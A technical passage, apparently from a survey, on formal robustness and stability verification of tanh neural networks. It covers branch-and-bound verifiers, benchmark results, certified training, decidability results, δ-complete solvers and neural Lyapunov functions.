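BaBSR, an older rule for ReLU networks, stops at an earlier point and drops the linear terms. Shi and colleagues adapted it to tanh for comparison, and the choice between it and their new estimate mattered more than the choice of splitting points. On a CIFAR-10 network of the size they call 4×100, the verifier proved 25 of 100 hard images without splitting. Splitting in the middle raised the number to 34 with the older rule and 48 with the new estimate. The table of splitting points added one more. At the same network size, the table added four images for sine units and eight for GeLU units, so much of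 the case for carefully chosen splitting points comes from functions other than tanh.

GenBaB saves time by leaving the limits on all other units unchanged after a cut, so the lines for the later layers stay as loose as they were. According to Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, GenBaB's developers, the α,β-CROWN team, have since added a procedure called Clip-and-Verify, which also tightens the limits on intermediate layers during the search. The team reported that this procedure reduced problem size and running time by more than half, but the result was for stability proofs, not image classifiers.

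### What has been proved on MNIST

The networks have names such as 6×100, which Shi and colleagues define as six layers with 100 hidden units each. The definition does not specify whether the six layers include the output layer. If they do, the network has 500 tanh units and six weight matrices; if not, it has 600 units and seven matrices. Either way, even 4×100 has at least one more hidden layer than the three-layer network.

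The table shows how many of the first 100 MNIST test images were proved robust. The last column gives an upper limit, excluding images for which a gradient attack found a counterexample, since no sound verifier can prove those robust.

| Tanh network | ε | CROWN's lines | DeepPoly's lines | PRIMA | Tuned slopes | Tuned slopes and splitting | Upper limit from attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
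| 6×100 | 0.006 | 18 | 38 | 61 | 65 | 65 | 94 |
| 9×100 | 0.006 | 44 | 18 | 52 | 58 | 59 | 96 |
| 6×200 | 0.002 | 24 | 39 | 68 | 72 | 78 | 97 |

Most of the progress comes from better lines. Tuning their slopes raises the number of images verified for 6×100 from 18 to 65. Splitting then adds none for 6×100, one for 9×100 and six for 6×200. Neither CROWN's nor DeepPoly's fixed lines are always better. DeepPoly's verify twice as many images as CROWN's for 6×100 but fewer than half as many for 9×100. In the two-input example, too, the best pair of lines depended on the quantity being bounded.

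These values of ε are tiny. With black at 0 and white at 1, the 256 grey levels in an ordinary 8-bit image file are 0.0039 apart. An ε of 0.006 therefore allows each pixel to change by at most one grey level, and an ε of 0.002 allows no change. The 78 proofs for 6×200 cover infinitely many real-valued images, but the original is the only one of them that an 8-bit file can store.

For 6×100, the verifier proved 65 images robust and the upper limit is 94, which leaves 29 unresolved. The number unresolved is 37 for 9×100 and 19 for 6×200. The verifier has neither proved these images robust nor found a counterexample. Some may be robust, but the bounds are too loose to prove it. Others may have a counterexample that the attack missed, because following the gradient leads to a local minimum of the margin, which may not be the global minimum. The robust share of the 100 images for 6×100 is therefore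 between 65% and 94%, and a report should give both figures. Anyone who needs a guarantee for a particular image has to treat an unresolved result as not verified.

More computing time would probably not close the gap for 6×100. Shi and colleagues observe that the initial bounds on the unresolved images are typically so loose that splitting can't tighten them enough. Each split improves the lines of one unit out of several hundred, and k rounds of splitting every subproblem can produce 2ᵏ subproblems.

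#### Newer results

In 2026, Kern and colleagues tested a larger MNIST network with six layers of 500 tanh units. Using α-CROWN's initial bounding lines, they certified only 10 images, compared with 27 on a sigmoid network of the same size. They certified more images on both networks with their own initial lines, and tuning the slopes helped further.

In a broader comparison, however, VeriNet, a verifier that runs on an ordinary processor and can split at tanh units, solved more tanh problems than α,β-CROWN. König (2025), in *Automated machine learning for neural network verification*, ran eight verifiers with their default settings on 79 published networks, with ε = 0.012 and a limit of one hour per image. Six of the MNIST networks use tanh. Three are fully connected, of size 6×500, and three are convolutional, which means they apply the same small filter all over the image. Each was tested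 on 100 images, giving 600 problems. VeriNet proved 527 and found 29 counterexamples, while α,β-CROWN proved 291, found 28 counterexamples and left 281 open.

VeriNet did far worse than α,β-CROWN on the networks in the table above, with 31, 16 and 30 proofs. The two studies used different networks and different versions of α,β-CROWN, and Shi and colleagues could not obtain a full licence for the commercial solver that VeriNet depends on. Versions of α,β-CROWN before GenBaB could not split at tanh units. In König's runs, the program took an average of 1.2 seconds on the problems it solved, with an hour allowed, so it apparently succeeded with its first bounds or not at all. König's figures therefore don't show how the present version would compare with VeriNet.

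None of these studies includes a fully connected tanh network with two hidden layers. Such a network should be easier to verify than the 4×100 network if the input, ε and training are the same. The pre-activation bounds of its first hidden layer are exact, because the minimum and maximum of a linear function over a box of pixel values can be computed exactly, so only the second hidden layer's bounds can be loose. Finding out how many images could be verified would require running a verifier on the network.

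### CIFAR-10

For CIFAR-10, Shi and colleagues trained their own networks and set ε to 1/255, one intensity level in each colour channel. With up to 300 seconds per image, GenBaB verified 49 of 100 images for the 4×100 tanh network and 10 of 100 for the 6×100 network. Without splitting, the figures were 25 and 6.

These figures cover only the first 100 images left after the researchers removed every image that CROWN could prove with its fixed lines and every image that an attack could break. The 49% is therefore a success rate on hard cases, and the rate over all images that withstand attack would be higher. A standard attack and a verifier much stronger than CROWN both failed on the 51 and 90 unresolved images.

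König did not filter in this way. α,β-CROWN solved 497 of 600 tanh problems on CIFAR-10, compared with 319 on MNIST, but 494 of the 497 were counterexamples and only 3 were proofs. At ε = 0.012, about three grey levels, most of the networks were not robust on most images. Many comparisons report a count of "solved" problems, which can be high because the networks are not robust. VeriNet solved none of the 600 CIFAR-10 problems within an hour and 3 GB of memory.

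### What makes a proof harder

Published experiments often change several things at once, so a simple calculation is a useful starting point. PyTorch draws the initial weights of a linear layer with n inputs uniformly between −1/√n and 1/√n. The absolute values of a unit's n weights average about 1/(2√n), so they add up to about √n/2. With 784 pixels the sum is about 14, so changing every pixel by up to ε moves a pre-activation in the first hidden layer by up to about 14ε. Training changes the weights, but the proportions are still informative.

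At ε = 0.006, the pre-activation can move by 0.084 in either direction. If its interval is centred on zero, the vertical gap between the two parallel lines of the earlier example is 0.0008. At ε = 0.06, the interval is ten times as wide and the gap is 0.48, about 600 times as large. König and colleagues measured the effect of ε on a convolutional tanh network for CIFAR-10. Every row of the table uses that network, the same 100 images and CROWN's standard lines.

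| ε | Images certified | Average lower bound on the margin |
|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 0 | −65.8 |
| 4/255 | 0 | −44.5 |
| 2/255 | 2 | −10.8 |
| 1/255 | 15 | −2.3 |

Reducing ε eightfold improves the average bound by a factor of almost 30. Tighter bounds explain only part of the gain in certified images, because a smaller region also contains fewer counterexamples.

A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 inputs, so √n/2 is about 28. The same ε therefore moves the first pre-activations twice as far as on MNIST, which makes the gap between the lines bounding tanh about eight times as large when the interval is short. No experiment isolates this effect. Photographs are also harder to classify than digits, so the margins start out smaller.

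A wider layer can pass on more error, because the absolute values of the weights that carry the error forward sum to about 5 for 100 units and about 11 for 500. In the tests by Shi and colleagues on CIFAR-10, widening four layers from 100 to 500 units reduced the number of proofs from 58 to 24 for sigmoid, from 60 to 22 for sine and from 82 to 39 for GeLU. They report no such comparison for tanh. The MNIST networks 6×100 and 6×200 don't isolate the effect of width, because the wider network had an ε only a third as large, which is presumably why it did better.

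Each additional layer multiplies the error from earlier layers, although backward substitution cancels part of it. For tanh on CIFAR-10, going from 4×100 to 6×100 reduced the number of proofs from 49 to 10. On MNIST, going from 6×100 to 9×100 at the same ε reduced it from 65 to 59, while the upper limit from attacks rose from 94 to 96. For sigmoid on CIFAR-10, the number of proofs rose from 58 to 64. Each network was trained separately and had its own set of 100 hard images, so a difference of a few images between two depths means little, but the drop for tanh on CIFAR-10 is too large to dismiss this way.

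Sigmoid networks are easier to verify than tanh networks in most of these comparisons. On MNIST, GenBaB verified 71 images for a 6×100 sigmoid network at ε = 0.015, two and a half times the ε at which it verified 65 for tanh. A likely reason is that the slope of tanh reaches 1 while that of sigmoid never exceeds 1/4, so with weights of similar size, a sigmoid network shrinks a disturbance much more at each layer. In König's MNIST runs, however, α,β-CROWN solved 306 of 600 sigmoid problems and 319 of 600 tanh problems at the same ε. Still, results for "S-shaped activations" that rest mainly on sigmoid networks may be too optimistic for tanh.

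### Training a network to be verifiable

The training method can matter more than the verifier. Ordinary training optimizes a network only for its answers on the training images and does not constrain its behaviour on nearby inputs. Shi and colleagues consider formal verification of such networks impossible unless ε is much smaller, since tiny changes to an image are enough to change their answers. They also suspect that the bounds on the MNIST networks are loose because the networks were trained without regard to robustness.

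Adversarial training replaces each training image with the worst nearby image that a gradient attack can find. The CIFAR-10 networks in the tests were trained this way with ε = 1/255, the same value used in verification. This training removes many real counterexamples and tends to flatten the network's response around each image. However, it doesn't directly tighten the verifier's bounds, so a network can withstand every known attack while its bounds are still too loose to prove robustness.

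Certified training includes the bounds in the training loss. It usually computes them by interval propagation, which takes little computation. For each training image, the program computes the lowest score the correct class could have and the highest score each rival class could have, and the loss treats these as the network's outputs. Gradient descent then reduces both the errors and the width of the intervals.

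Training can narrow the bounds in a tanh network by shrinking the weights or by pushing units into the flat ends of the tanh curve, where they are nearly constant and need no splitting. Either way, the network passes on less detail about the image, which helps explain the loss of accuracy.

Ladner and colleagues give figures for convolutional networks trained with MTL-IBP, which combines a loss from attacks with a loss from interval bounds. α,β-CROWN had a time limit of 1,000 seconds for each of 10,000 test images. "Wide" means a wider version of the same design.

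| CIFAR-10 network | ε | Correct on clean images | Correct and proved robust | Timed out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 2/255 | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
| Wide | 2/255 | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% |
| Standard | 8/255 | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% |
| Wide | 8/255 | 57.7% | 34.6% | 1.3% |

Convolutional networks trained only for accuracy can exceed 95% on CIFAR-10, though they are usually larger. At ε = 2/255, obtaining the guarantee for two thirds of the images therefore lowers ordinary accuracy by about ten percentage points. At 8/255, the network misclassifies more than four in ten unaltered photographs. However, verification is much more often conclusive, and hardly any problem times out.

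Unresolved cases can distort a comparison between networks. At 2/255, the wide network has a lower proved rate than the standard network, 60.3% against 66.0%, but it also has more than twice as many timeouts. If all the unresolved images turned out to be robust, the wide network would reach 74.6% and the standard one 72.6%. The results therefore show which network is easier to verify, but not which is more robust. Someone who needs proofs may still reasonably prefer the standard network.

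### ReLU networks and the 2026 competition

In the study by König, α,β-CROWN solved 2,247 of 2,500 ReLU problems on MNIST (90%), but only 53% of the tanh problems at the same ε. The ReLU group includes many smaller networks, such as 3×50, so the activation function is not the only difference between the two groups.

Ladner and colleagues report that α,β-CROWN came first in the regular track of VNN-COMP 2026, the most recent ranking, with 2,344 of 2,400 possible points. It had also won in 2023, 2024 and 2025. Vibecheck came second with 2,279 points and PyRAT third with 1,814. Vibecheck is a new tool that a Stony Brook University team created in two months with the coding agent Claude Code.

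α,β-CROWN solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the regular track, or 94%, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. A single benchmark, safeNLP, accounts for 1,080 of the solved problems. Its networks classify sentences and have 30 inputs and one hidden layer of 128 ReLU units. The ranking gives each of the 24 benchmarks equal weight, but the count of solved problems does not, so the 94% owes a good deal to one set of small networks.

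The benchmark closest in shape to the tanh classifiers is CORA, which has fully connected ReLU networks of size 7×250 for MNIST, CIFAR-10 and a set of photographed house numbers. With 30 seconds per problem, α,β-CROWN proved 25 of the 180 problems, refuted 127 and left 28 open. SuperSimple, which uses attacks and tuned slopes but never splits, proved 21. On safeNLP, whose networks have 30 inputs, α,β-CROWN proved 418 and SuperSimple 161. The additional techniques in a leading verifier thus gain little on wide ReLU classifiers with hundreds of pixels, much as splitting gained little for tanh on MNIST.

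The competition report lists the make-up of the networks in 25 of the 30 benchmarks in the two tracks, and none of these networks uses tanh units. Descriptions of several new benchmarks were still missing. Four of the listed benchmarks, which combine sigmoid units with ReLU, are the competition's closest test of tanh, and α,β-CROWN solved 400 of their 407 problems. According to König, the 2022 edition still included tanh networks.

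The score of 94% is therefore no evidence of how often a verifier will succeed on a tanh network, and the ranking may differ too. Bright, which came seventh, supports only ReLU networks, and Vibecheck's description mentions tuned slopes only for ReLU. Even for α,β-CROWN, which does support tanh, the competition result is a poor guide to how the tool would perform for a newcomer, because teams choose settings for each benchmark in advance and have had no reason to do so for tanh. Wrong answers from the tanh part of a verifier would also go unnoticed in the competition.

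## A threshold query put to exact and near-exact solvers

A threshold query asks whether an output can pass a given limit. Pulina and Tacchella's *An Abstraction-Refinement Approach to Verification of Artificial Neural Networks* (2010) checked such limits for a network that modelled an industrial robot arm. To their knowledge, nobody had formally verified a learned function of this kind before.

### The robot arm of 2010

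The network predicted the position of the arm's tip along one axis from the angles of six joints. It had one hidden layer of three sigmoid units and a linear output, for a total of 25 parameters. The training data were 141 simulated positions, all within 0.35 metres of the centre of the workspace, so a prediction outside ±0.35 metres would be a mistake. Cross-validation, which tests a network on examples left out of its training, gave a typical error of 0.024 metres.

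The solver, HySAT, received boxes in place of the sigmoid curve. The slope of the sigmoid never exceeds 1/4, so the curve rises by at most p/4 over a step of length p. Pulina and Tacchella cut the pre-activation axis into such steps and allowed the unit any value in a box of height p/4 on each step. The possible outputs of this coarser network include all outputs of the real one. Its description consists of linear inequalities joined by "and" and "or", which HySAT can search for a violation. The procedure was a loop:

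1. Build the boxes, starting with p = 0.5, and search for a violation of the limit.
2. If there is none, the limit also holds for the real network. Stop.
3. If there is one, run the real network at the midpoint of the input region that HySAT returned. If the output breaks the limit, stop with a real counterexample.
4. Otherwise the counterexample is spurious, a product of the boxes. Divide p by 1.1 and start again.

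The limits of ±0.35 and ±0.55 both failed. The tightest limit they could prove was ±0.575, 64% wider than the ±0.35 they wanted. That proof took 11 rounds and about six seconds, and p had shrunk to about 0.19 by the end.

The spurious counterexamples were useful as training data. At the first one, the network predicted 0.484 metres where the simulator gave 0.17, an error 13 times the typical one. Pulina and Tacchella added this point to the training data with its correct value and retrained, after which they could prove ±0.4. Adding a second point tightened the limit to ±0.355. When they instead trained ten networks with one random extra example each in place of the first point, the best limits ranged from ±0.47 to ±0.6.

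A blog commentary, *Thoughts on “An Abstraction-Refinement Approach to Verification of Artificial Neural Networks”* (2016), objects that a programmer who needs an output between two limits can simply clip it. Clipping does keep the output within the limits, but a clipped prediction of 0.35 metres would still be wrong at a point where the arm's tip is at 0.17 metres, and clipping doesn't show where such points are.

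The method scaled badly even with three units. Pulina and Tacchella repeated one easy check, for the limit ±0.65, with finer boxes. HySAT needed 0.13 seconds at p = 0.5, 30 seconds at p = 0.05 and about 27 hours at p = 0.005. Making the steps a tenth as long gives each unit ten times as many steps, so three units have up to 1,000 times as many combinations. With 200 units the factor would be up to 10²⁰⁰. General-purpose solvers that took a whole network as one formula later handled networks with about 20 hidden units.

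### Whether an exact answer always exists

Pulina and Tacchella used boxes partly because, they wrote, the theories of functions like the sigmoid are undecidable, which means that no algorithm can answer every question in them. Undecidability is known for real arithmetic with both the exponential and the sine, but sigmoid and tanh need only the exponential. The logician Alfred Tarski proved that an algorithm can decide every statement about real numbers built from addition, multiplication and comparison, and he asked whether this remains possible when eˣ is added.

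Isac, Zohar and colleagues (2023), in *DNN Verification, Reachability, and the Exponential Function Problem*, studied networks that may mix ReLU, sigmoid, tanh and NLReLU units. NLReLU is a rarely used function defined as ln(max(x, 0) + 1). They proved that an algorithm that decides every query about such networks exists if and only if Tarski's exponential function problem has a positive answer.

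One direction is short. Wherever the network contains h = tanh(z), write instead

(eᶻ + e⁻ᶻ)·h = eᶻ − e⁻ᶻ

Floating-point weights are fractions, so the query can be written as a statement in Tarski's language. An algorithm for his problem would therefore decide every query about a tanh network.

For the other direction, one has to express Tarski's statements as network queries. A query offers addition, multiplication by fixed weights and the activation functions, but not the product of two variables. A logarithm would supply it, because ln(a·b) = ln a + ln b for positive a and b, and the other signs follow case by case. For x ≥ 1 the logarithm is NLReLU(x − 1). For x between 0 and 1, Isac and colleagues combine three functions:

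σ⁻¹(x) − 2·tanh⁻¹(x) + NLReLU(x) = ln x

A query can use the inverses because x = tanh(b) is a valid constraint on b. The remaining obstacle is that a network query can express only whether some input exists, while Tarski's statements may alternate "for every" with "there is". The proof overcomes this by using the function exp(1/(1 + x²)). Macintyre and Wilkie had shown how to rewrite any statement about that function as a statement of existence. They had also shown that deciding all such existence statements would settle Tarski's problem.

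This argument depends on NLReLU because the first two terms of the formula add up to ln x − ln(1 + x), and only NLReLU supplies the ln(1 + x) needed to leave ln x. The equivalence is therefore unproved for networks with only tanh units, which might be decidable even if Tarski's problem is not. Isac and colleagues hoped to remove NLReLU in later work.

Macintyre and Wilkie also proved in 1996 that Tarski's problem has a positive answer if Schanuel's conjecture is true for real numbers. According to the conjecture, if n numbers have no linear relation with rational coefficients, then among those numbers and their exponentials there are at least n that together satisfy no polynomial equation with rational coefficients. The proof needs the conjecture to handle exact zeros. A computer can prove that an expression is not zero by calculating enough digits, but it cannot prove that an expression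 is zero this way. If the conjecture holds, every exact zero has an algebraic reason that a search will eventually find.

Both questions were still open in the 2026 literature. In June, Berarducci and Gallinaro (2026), in *On the elementary theory of the real exponential field*, gave a new proof that decidability follows from the conjecture. In November, D'Aquino and Eterović (2026), in *Revisiting the conjectures of Shapiro and Schanuel*, still needed the conjecture for their main theorem. A positive answer might not help engineers much. Berarducci and Gallinaro show that, under the conjecture, a simple system of axioms settles every statement about the real exponential. The resulting algorithm lists all possible proofs until it finds one of the statement or its negation, which could take too long to be practical.

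#### One hidden layer

Ivanov, Weimer and colleagues (2018), in *Verisig*, proved that reachability, the question of whether the outputs can lie in a given set, is decidable for sigmoid networks with one hidden layer. They add that similar results hold for tanh. The idea is to make the exponentials of the inputs the new variables. In the two-input network from earlier, set t₁ = e^x₁ and t₂ = e^x₂. Then

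tanh(x₁ + x₂) = (t₁²t₂² − 1)/(t₁²t₂² + 1)

which contains no exponential, so Tarski's original algorithm applies. A second hidden layer spoils this, because its units take exponentials of such fractions, and no change of variables turns all of them into polynomials.

Ivanov and colleagues assume that the exponential of every bias, and of every input limit after rescaling, is a rational number. They call their assumptions mild, but read literally, this one excludes every PyTorch network with a nonzero bias in its hidden layer, because floating-point biases are rational and no rational number except 0 has a rational exponential. Changing each number very slightly avoids the problem. An input limit of 0.4, for example, can be replaced by ln 1.5 ≈ 0.405, which makes t₁ range from 2/3 to 3/2. The answer is then exact for a problem very close to the original.

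#### With a tolerance

The general problem becomes decidable if we allow a small error and ask whether the largest output reaches −ε instead of 0. Isac and colleagues cite a result that this relaxed version is NP-complete for every unit whose slope has a limit, including tanh.

They also prove that this form is general enough. Any property made of linear conditions on the outputs, joined by "and", "or" and "not", reduces to a single threshold on a slightly larger network. To express that p ≥ 0 and q ≥ 0 both hold, for example, one adds two ReLU units and computes

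−ReLU(−p) − ReLU(−q)

which is at least 0 exactly when both conditions hold. In this construction the tolerance applies only to the final output. Isac and colleagues consider it more natural to allow a small error at every unit, and one family of solvers already does so.

### Answers up to δ

dReal is a solver for formulas that contain functions such as tanh, sine and the exponential. It takes a small number δ, 0.001 by default, and is δ-complete, which means that it always ends with one of two answers. "Unsat" means that the formula has no solution, and this answer is exact. "δ-sat" means that the formula has a solution if each constraint may be off by δ. When the exact formula has no solution but the relaxed one does, both answers are correct and the solver may give either.

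The solver keeps an interval for every variable, which together form a box, and alternates between pruning and splitting. Pruning uses each constraint to remove values that cannot belong to a solution. When pruning no longer makes progress, the solver splits an interval in half, creating two boxes. It discards a box when any of its intervals becomes empty. If it discards every box, it returns "unsat". If a box becomes so small that every constraint holds within δ, it returns "δ-sat".

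Pruning is stronger than interval propagation because it also works backwards from the output. For the property y < 1.19 on the earlier two-input network, the solver looks for a violation, an input with g₁ − g₂ ≥ 1.19. Forward propagation gives g₁ ≤ 0.869 and g₂ ≥ −0.869. Since −g₂ is at most 0.869, g₁ must be at least 1.19 − 0.869 = 0.321, so b₁ is at least artanh 0.321 = 0.333. Since b₁ = h₁ + h₂ and h₂ is at most 0.664, h₁ must be at least −0.331. The same reasoning for g₂ and b₂ gives h₁ ≤ 0.331. This halves the range of h₁, which lowers the maximum of g₁ for the next round.

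| Round | g₁ at most | g₁ at least | b₁ at least | h₁ within |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.869 | 0.321 | 0.333 | ±0.331 |
| 2 | 0.760 | 0.430 | 0.460 | ±0.204 |
| 3 | 0.700 | 0.490 | 0.536 | ±0.128 |
| 4 | 0.660 | 0.530 | 0.591 | ±0.073 |
| 5 | 0.628 | 0.562 | 0.636 | ±0.028 |
| 6 | 0.599 | 0.591 | 0.679 | no value left |

In the sixth round, b₁ requires h₁ ≥ 0.015 and b₂ requires h₁ ≤ −0.015. No input satisfies both, which proves y < 1.19 without any splits. Interval propagation alone needed seven boxes to prove the much weaker bound y < 1.5.

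The same network also shows how a δ answer can mislead. The true maximum of y is 1.1621, so no input reaches 1.163. With δ = 0.001, the solver may accept any y above 1.162, which includes the output at (0.4, −0.4). It can then return "δ-sat" with a tiny box around that input, although the property y < 1.163 is true. Running the network on the input gives 1.1621, which shows that it is not a counterexample. A smaller δ prevents this false alarm. In this network, the permitted errors can add up to about nine times δ at the threshold, so with δ = 0.00001 they cannot make up the difference of 0.0009, and the solver has to return "unsat". In a wider network, many more errors enter each sum, so δ has to be smaller for the same difference.

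Because "unsat" is exact, δ does not weaken a proof. It affects only the reported violations, which are easy to check. Depth is not an obstacle in principle, since Ivanov and colleagues point out that reachability is δ-decidable for networks with any number of layers. The number of boxes limits the approach. If pruning helped little and each input needed 800 intervals, two inputs would give 640,000 boxes and the robot arm's six would give about 3 × 10¹⁷. dReal is therefore best suited to systems with few variables, such as those in stability proofs.

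### Replacing the curve with short straight pieces

Another substitute keeps the exact search but replaces the tanh curve with chords, which are straight segments joining points on the curve. Over an interval of width w, the gap between the chord and the curve is at most w²/8 times the largest absolute value of the second derivative. For tanh, that value never exceeds 4/(3√3) ≈ 0.77, so the gap is at most 0.77·w²/8, or 0.00096 when w = 0.1. A chain of 80 such chords therefore follows tanh from −4 to 4 with an error below 0.001. Beyond ±4, the curve is within 0.0007 of ±1, so a constant is good enough.

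A band of 0.001 around the chords contains the whole curve, so anything proved for the band also holds for tanh. Mixed-integer programming can describe the band exactly. Let piece k run from zₖ to zₖ₊₁, and let its chord be sₖz + cₖ. Each piece gets a variable dₖ that must be 0 or 1 and a variable uₖ that carries the pre-activation if it falls in that piece:

Σₖ dₖ = 1, zₖdₖ ≤ uₖ ≤ zₖ₊₁dₖ, z = Σₖ uₖ

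−0.001 ≤ h − Σₖ (sₖuₖ + cₖdₖ) ≤ 0.001

Exactly one dₖ is 1, which forces every other uₖ to 0 and selects the correct chord. The solver combines these constraints for all units with the linear layers and the negated property. It first lets the dₖ take fractional values, which gives an ordinary linear program, and then fixes them to 0 or 1 one at a time. If no solution exists, the property is proved. If there is a solution, the network has to be run on that input, because the violation may lie in the band but not on the tanh curve.

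With 80 pieces for each of its 200 units, the digit network needs 16,000 0–1 variables, one per piece. There are 80²⁰⁰, or about 10³⁸¹, ways to choose one piece per unit. A ReLU network of the same size needs 200 such variables and has about 10⁶⁰ combinations. The solver rules out most combinations in large groups, but the comparison gives an idea of how much harder the tanh curve makes the search.

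The number of pieces can be reduced in two ways. The first is to use short pieces where tanh bends and long ones where it is nearly straight, around 0 and beyond 2. About 38 pieces then achieve the same error as 80 equal ones. The second, which has a larger effect, is to compute pre-activation bounds first. In the earlier estimate for ε = 0.006, a first-layer pre-activation moves by at most about 0.084 in either direction, which two pieces cover. One in the second hidden layer moves by at most about 0.42 either way, which takes nine. A local robustness query then needs about 1,100 pieces instead of 16,000. Only a query over the whole range of inputs needs the full count.

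With the weights assumed in that estimate, an error of 0.001 per unit in the first hidden layer grows about fivefold, to 0.005, at the next pre-activations and is at most 0.006 after the second tanh. The difference between two scores can then be off by about 0.06. A digit whose true margin is larger than this can be proved robust if the solver finishes. A smaller margin requires shorter pieces.

Ivanov and colleagues compared a piecewise linear, mixed-integer encoding of sigmoid networks, solved by the commercial optimiser Gurobi, with their own method, which treats the network's values as a physical system evolving in time. At similar accuracy, the mixed-integer method was faster for small networks and for those with few layers. Its running time grew exponentially with the number of layers, while theirs grew linearly. The mixed-integer method is therefore faster for a network with two hidden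 layers, as long as the network is not too wide.

### Refining only where the candidate is wrong

Most of those 16,000 pieces are unnecessary for any one query. Marabou, the verifier that Shmuel and Katz extended with joint constraints, can start with a coarse enclosure of each S-shaped unit and refine it only where needed to rule out a spurious counterexample. It handles tanh as a rescaled sigmoid.

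The two-input network illustrates this, again with the property y < 1.19. The parallel lines from earlier allow y to reach 1.197, so a linear solver finds a candidate violation at the input (0.4, −0.4). The value of h₁ cancels, so we can set it to 0. The candidate then has b₁ = 0.664 and g₁ = 0.598. The network cannot produce these values, because tanh 0.664 is 0.581. So g₁ is too high, and g₂ is too low by the same amount. The value of h₂ is already correct, because its upper line touches the curve at that point.

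The remedy is a new line for g₁, the tangent to tanh at 0.664:

g₁ ≤ 0.662·b₁ + 0.141

The line lies above tanh on the whole interval, so it is a valid constraint, and it excludes the candidate. Adding this line and its mirror image for g₂ lowers the largest possible y to 1.162, the true maximum, which proves the property. The line has the same slope that gradient descent found earlier, but here one wrong candidate was enough to find it.

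A tangent can remove the candidate because it lay above the curve in a region where tanh bends downwards. If it had lain between the curve and the chord below it, any straight line that removed it would also have cut off part of the curve. The solver would then have to split the interval at that point and use a separate chord on each side, which doubles the number of cases for that unit. This method improves on Pulina and Tacchella's 2010 loop by refining one unit at one place, whereas their loop shrank every box in the network whenever a candidate proved spurious. In the worst case, the solver still has to split many units many times.

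### Room to spare

Enough splitting proves any property that holds with some margin, but the number of boxes needed depends on the size of that margin. Suppose the output stays at least m below the limit. Interval bounds on a small box are too high by an amount roughly proportional to the box's width, so the boxes have to be about as narrow as m. With linear bounds, the excess shrinks with the square of the width, so boxes about as narrow as √m are enough. For the robot arm's six inputs, a margin ten times smaller can therefore require a million times as many boxes with interval bounds and a thousand times as many with linear bounds.

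If the property holds with equality at some inputs, splitting can go on forever. In the two-input network, for example, y ≥ 0 whenever x₁ ≥ x₂, and y is exactly 0 when x₁ = x₂. A verifier trying to prove that y ≥ 0 on this region soon settles the boxes away from the diagonal of the square. On a box that the diagonal crosses, however small, its lower bound for y is slightly negative. Each time the verifier halves the sides, the number of undecided boxes along the diagonal doubles. A solver like dReal does stop, but it returns "δ-sat" at any precision, which doesn't settle whether the property holds. It does so because points on the diagonal come within δ of violating the property, however small δ is.

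The property is true and has a two-line proof. If x₁ ≥ x₂, then h₂ ≥ 0, so b₁ − b₂ = 2h₂ ≥ 0. Since tanh is increasing, g₁ ≥ g₂ and hence y ≥ 0. The proof compares b₁ with b₂ directly, which separate intervals for the two cannot do. Exact ties of this kind are also why Tarski's problem is hard. Computing enough digits shows whether a limit holds or is violated when the margin is clear, but establishing a tie requires an algebraic reason.

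Engineers usually avoid ties by proving a slightly weaker statement. For the same inputs, y ≥ −0.001 holds with a margin, so splitting proves it after finitely many steps. A difference of a thousandth is unlikely to matter for a steering command, but it is more of a problem for a Lyapunov function, whose definition requires a tie at the rest point.

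## A stability proof over a region

A swinging pendulum with friction comes to rest because it keeps losing energy. A Lyapunov function extends this argument to systems that have no obvious energy. Suppose the state x of a system changes at the rate ẋ = f(x) and the system has a rest point at x = 0, so that f(0) = 0. A function V is a Lyapunov function on a region around 0 if

V(0) = 0

V(x) > 0 and V̇(x) = ∇V(x)·f(x) < 0 for every other x in the region

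The gradient ∇V contains the slope of V in each direction, and V̇ is the rate at which V changes along a path. Each condition involves only one state at a time, so checking it doesn't require solving the equations of motion.

These conditions do not yet prove that the system settles, because a path could leave the region while V is still falling. To rule this out, the proof uses a level c for which the set of states with V(x) ≤ c lies inside the region without touching its edge. A path that starts in this set cannot leave it, since V would have to rise. Such a set is a region of attraction, which means that every path that starts there stays there and converges to the rest point. The domain of attraction is the set of all starting states from which the system converges to that point, and a proof usually covers only part of it.

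A small tanh network is a good candidate for V. It has a gradient everywhere, whereas a ReLU network has kinks where V̇ is undefined. The tanh network's inputs are the few numbers that describe the state, so the verifier can split the input region, which was infeasible with 784 pixels.

### Training, checking and retraining

Training alone does not produce a Lyapunov function, because the conditions have to hold at every state and not just at the sampled ones. In 2019 Chang, Roohi and Gao introduced neural Lyapunov control, which trains a controller and a Lyapunov network together in a loop:

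1. Train both on sampled states, with a penalty wherever a condition fails.
2. Ask dReal for a state in the region that violates a condition.
3. If dReal finds one, add it to the training data and return to step 1. If there is none, the proof is complete.

Calling a solver in every round is slow. In *Lyapunov-stable Neural Control for State and Output Feedback*, Yang, Dai and colleagues (2024) instead use gradients to search for violations, and run the verifier only after training.

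The counterexamples matter even when the controller seems to work in simulation. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2025) trained networks to balance a pole on a moving cart in *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling*. Without the counterexample stage, every simulated path from the claimed region converged, but no network passed a gradient attack or formal verification. All the networks trained with that stage passed both.

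### Aiming for the whole domain

The early loop had another weakness: it produced a Lyapunov function only on a region chosen in advance, which could be much smaller than the domain of attraction. A theorem by Vladimir Zubov describes a function that captures the whole domain. It says that if W lies between 0 and 1, is zero only at the rest point, approaches 1 at the edge of a set and satisfies

∇W(x)·f(x) = −Ψ(x)·(1 − W(x))

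for a function Ψ that is positive away from the rest point, then, under mild conditions, that set is exactly the domain of attraction.

For example, the system ẋ = −x + x³ converges to 0 from any starting point between −1 and 1 and diverges from any starting point beyond them. The function W = x² solves Zubov's equation with Ψ = 2x², because 2x(−x + x³) = −2x²(1 − x²). The set W < 1 is the interval from −1 to 1, which is the whole domain of attraction.

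Most systems have no such formula, so *Physics-Informed Neural Network Lyapunov Functions* (Liu, Meng and colleagues, 2023) trains a network to solve the equation approximately. The loss penalises wrong values on the boundary and any difference between the two sides of the equation at random states. It can also include values of W computed from simulated paths. Because the trained network is only an approximate solution, it still needs a proof.

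### The Van der Pol oscillator

Their main example is the Van der Pol oscillator run backwards in time:

ẋ₁ = −x₂, ẋ₂ = x₁ − (1 − x₁²)·x₂

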